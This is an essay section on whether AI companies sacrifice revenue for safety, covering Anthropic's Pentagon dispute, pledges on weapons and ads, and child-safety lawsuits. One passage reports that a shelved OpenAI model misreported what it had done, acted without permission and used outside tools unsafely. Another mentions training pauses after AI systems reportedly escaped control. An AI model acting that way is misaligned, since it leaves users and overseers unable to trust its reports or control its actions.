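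Investors don't seem to mind limits on their votes. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies may be better able to insist on extra votes, so the figures don't show that founder control improves returns. But they suggest that a company can limit shareholders' votes and still raise money.

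The argument shows only that founders can protect a mission if they want to. Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta left him free to accept a material fall in engagement to reduce the spread of falsehoods on Facebook, but he chose not to.

Being a PBC lets a willing board accept a permanent loss and say so openly, and special shares can protect that board from investors who object. Neither forces an unwilling board to accept the loss. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to doing so, since it can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. But it would have to use that power against colleagues who, as in 2023, might have the staff and investors on their side.

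### Remedies after a share sale

In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced her report, Lévesque argues that going public will further weaken companies' incentives to put mission first but will also give outsiders new ways to hold them to their promises. One is shareholder activism, in which a campaigner buys shares and proposes, for example, that the company publish its safety tests. At Anthropic, however, the founders' 50.1 per cent also applies to shareholder proposals, so a proposal they oppose will fail even if most other shareholders support it, though a large protest vote might still embarrass them.

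Securities law, which requires listed companies to be truthful with investors, may be more useful. If a company falsely told investors that it tested every model before release, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would have a financial reason to sue, which they lack when enforcing a PBC's public purpose. But the law penalises misleading statements rather than harmful products, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gadinis, who is more hopeful about disclosure, told Ortutay that listed companies face many more questions from investors and answer them partly to build trust.

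Much of what listed companies disclose is about risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. People could learn from such a document how a company expects its products to affect them, but they would still need a regulator or a right to sue to do anything about it.

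## Decisions in which responsibility cost money

Lévesque found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all put money before mission when the two conflicted. Some recent decisions seem to contradict her finding, while others fit it well. They are easier to compare if we ask what was at stake, what the company chose, who put pressure on it, and what happened to its business afterwards.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

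American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It did not object to military work in general, since its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

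Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. As models improve, the reliability argument could stop applying, but the surveillance argument would become stronger. Anthropic added that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its founding purpose.

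The customer pressing Anthropic to accept the clause also had government powers. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

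Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that officials had kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. One official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose these wider penalties.

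On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had attributed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

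Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic can therefore sell to other agencies, but remains shut out of Pentagon work. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

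### What the refusal cost

The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 at roughly $9 billion, so the company was risking about 1 per cent of its revenue. The designation was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would have been more than a fifth of the $9 billion.

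Hegseth had named the penalty before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract. This makes the refusal unusually good evidence that a company will risk a large loss for a principle. But accepting the clause might also have been expensive. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, and some of them might have left. Even employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

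The predicted collapse didn't happen. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the blacklisting, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Quartz reports that Claude downloads rose 51 per cent that weekend. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent in a day. That could still be a small share of users. If one in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, about four in 1,000 did so that day.

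Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion by April and, according to Fortune (2026), $47 billion in May. Quartz attributes this growth mainly to business customers, many of whom wanted Claude Code, a tool for programmers. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled in about two months. Large companies seldom sign such contracts for moral reasons, so the refusal should not be credited with most of the growth.

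Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin had also suspended the penalties challenged in her court within a month, so they never had their full effect on the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that, whatever the courts decide, customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

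In terms of the single-firm test, Anthropic faced a large and very uncertain loss (*c*) in February and gained more revenue from people who approved (*r*) than it could have counted on. Nobody can observe what it would have earned by giving in, so its accounts still don't show whether refusing was more profitable.

People also disagree about whether the refusal was responsible. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how to fight a war. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which Thayer says an objecting company may do. It was asking to keep two limits in a contract, and the Pentagon was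 free to reject them.

The public benefit is equally uncertain. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal may not prevent any surveillance. Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. The refusal did make the terms of military AI contracts a public issue.

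### A model that OpenAI did not release

Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

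OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved its newest AI model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely. The company said it would work on the safety of later models instead.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. The pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it paused certain training runs for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. The pressure to pause came mainly from its own researchers, after a summer of reports about AI systems escaping control. OpenAI was also under competitive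 pressure to continue, and both companies were preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI has not said what either decision cost. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an improvement. Fortune reports annualised revenue of more than $40 billion for OpenAI, or about $3.3 billion a month. If the shelved model would have raised sales by 3 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, a month's delay cost about $100 million. The company could afford that, but it might also have lost some customers to competitors permanently.

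The faults that stopped the release would also have annoyed customers. A business that pays an agent to update its records wants to know whether the agent did it, and may sue if the agent does something nobody authorised. So shelving the model was partly ordinary quality control. Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update was different, because users had liked it in tests. A better test of the company's willingness to lose money would be a model that customers loved and that mainly harmed other people.

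### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI Principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

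Press reports valued the contract at as little as $9 million, although internal emails suggested that such work could eventually bring in $250 million a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, so the contract was worth less than 0.01 per cent of revenue by the first figure and about 0.2 per cent by the second. Losing scarce AI engineers could easily have cost more, so withdrawing may have been the profitable choice.

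Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the decision in a blog post. They cited growing international competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, with like-minded companies and governments working together on goals including national security. This is a serious argument, and a person could sincerely have come to hold it between 2018 and 2025 as relations between the United States and China worsened.

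Google's commercial position had changed too. By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to military or national security work. In July 2025, Google received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, about the same size as Anthropic's. Staff also seem to have had less influence than in 2018, when Google gave way to protesters. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

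These facts fit a change of conviction and a search for revenue equally well, and Google may have had both motives. They do show that the pledge protected nobody once Google no longer wanted to keep it, because it was a statement on a website that the company could edit without asking a regulator, a customer or the people its products might harm.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

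Jared Kaplan defended the change by saying that competitors would continue regardless. Anthropic also argued that it might need some protections that no single developer could provide, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. The pressure came from rivals and the lack of common rules, much as in the two-firm game. Anthropic published the new policy in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, but his demand concerned the use of finished models rather than training, and there is no evidence that one led to the other.

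The old promise cost the company little money in 2023, when its models were far from the level that would have triggered a pause. By 2026, a year in which its revenue more than tripled within a few months, a pause could have cost it billions. Outsiders learn very little from a company's willingness to make a conditional promise like this, because the promise costs little until the condition is close to being met.

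ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident they are safe. He said the same day that AI now lets the company drive at 200 miles an hour, up from 60, and that it might choose to go at 90 while it works out how to do so safely.

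On those figures, the company would give up more than half of its possible speed and still move 50% faster than before. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei could therefore keep his promise while the company accelerated rapidly. Unlike the 2023 policy, the promise doesn't specify what result would make the company stop, which makes it harder to show that he has broken it.

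### Advertising in chatbots

The companies have also chosen different ways to earn money. In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription, and the tests began the next month. It argued that advertising would let more people use ChatGPT without paying. It promised to keep advertisements separate from answers and away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and not to sell users' conversations to advertisers.

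Anthropic pledged in February that Claude would carry no advertisements, and its Super Bowl commercials mocked the idea of chatbots with ads. Its main argument was that people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and a company that earns money from advertising has a reason to keep them talking even when a short answer would serve them better. The same conflict arises on social media. Altman replied that the commercials were dishonest about how OpenAI's advertising would work, and that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

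The two pledges differ greatly in cost because the companies have different customers. Suppose, using invented figures for users and advertising, that advertising would earn $5 a year for each free user. A company with 900 million free users and annualised revenue of $40 billion would give up $4.5 billion by refusing it, or about 11 per cent of revenue. A company with 20 million free users and annualised revenue of $47 billion would give up $100 million, or about 0.2 per cent. ChatGPT's free audience is certainly much larger than Claude's, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which would object if Claude recommended an advertiser's product to their staff.

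Anthropic's pledge is therefore probably compatible with profit, and it gave the company a good subject for its own advertising. Users still benefit from the absence of advertisements, whatever the motive, but the pledge is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if most of its users paid nothing. The company also said it would explain its reasons if it had to reconsider, so it has not bound itself permanently.

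OpenAI's argument also deserves some weight. A student who can't afford a subscription may be better off with advertisements than with no chatbot or a much worse one. The moral question is whether OpenAI will keep advertising separate from the answers once a large part of its revenue depends on advertising. It could delete its present rules, as Google did with similar ones.

### Lawsuits that came after the harm

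In some cases courts and state governments forced companies to change. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. The company added warnings and a separate model for teenagers, then announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. It cited questions from regulators and news reports about how such chats might affect teenagers.

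The company said that fewer than a tenth of its users had declared that they were under 18, although children often lie about their age. Banning minors meant giving up some of its keenest users, a sacrifice it made under threat of larger losses. It agreed to settle with several families in January 2026 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. In December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, though investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion.

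The lawsuits must have hurt Character.AI, and the ban may have too. But Google had hired the company's founders in 2024, and larger companies had begun to offer similar chatbots, so the bankruptcy is hard to attribute to responsibility, or the lack of it, alone. It does illustrate a limit that Askell and colleagues identified, which is that people harmed by a company that has run out of money may have little left to claim.

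OpenAI, which has far more money, faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August, and it introduced parental controls in September. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

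Social media cases have gone as far as jury verdicts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing products that harmed a young woman who began using them as a child. It awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. Both companies disputed the verdicts against them.

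Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in $4.2 million in roughly 11 minutes. One award of that size gives the company almost no financial reason to change its products. But thousands of similar claims are pending. If 2,000 of them ended in the same award, Meta would owe $8.4 billion, about 4 per cent of a year's revenue, which its managers could not ignore. This is how *l*, the avoided liability, could close the gap in the single-firm test.

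The dates show how late the pressure arrived.

| Product | Harm at issue | Lawsuit | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Death of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | No open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Death of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Instagram | Harm to teenagers' mental health over several years | State attorneys general, October 2023 | Restricted accounts for teenagers, September 2024 |

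In all three cases the change followed both the harm and the lawsuit. News coverage and new laws also added pressure for change, so the order alone doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused it. Liability may still prevent harm, and it may well work best on companies that have seen others sued. Such a company might quietly drop a dangerous feature before anyone used it, and the table would not include that decision because there would be no victim or lawsuit.

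### Which decisions become public

One clear example would refute the claim that companies never risk serious losses for the sake of people outside them, and Anthropic's refusal comes close to being one. Cases like these can't show how often companies take such risks, because nobody has a list of all the occasions on which they could have.

The public is much more likely to learn that a company refused money on principle than that it compromised. Companies have good reason to announce a refusal, which may attract customers and staff, and little reason to announce that they gave in. Suppose companies face 100 conflicts between principle and revenue, refuse the money in 10 and take it in 90. If 8 of the refusals and 8 of the compromises become known, a newspaper reader will conclude that companies act on principle half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

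In Anthropic's dispute, the company's refusal to drop two restrictions was front-page news, and Amodei explained it in a public statement. Its agreement to drop most of the others attracted much less notice, though the court's order records it. The restrictions it agreed to drop may not have mattered much, but outsiders could not have judged that while the negotiations were private.

The bias can also run the other way. As Metcalf and colleagues pointed out, companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. Leaks and lawsuits, meanwhile, mostly expose bad decisions. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so counting famous cases cannot settle the matter.

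A better count would require researchers to choose which decisions to include before knowing how they turned out. A company could record every product change its safety staff recommended, with the expected cost and the managers' decision, and let an outside auditor publish the totals. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably write much of this down already.
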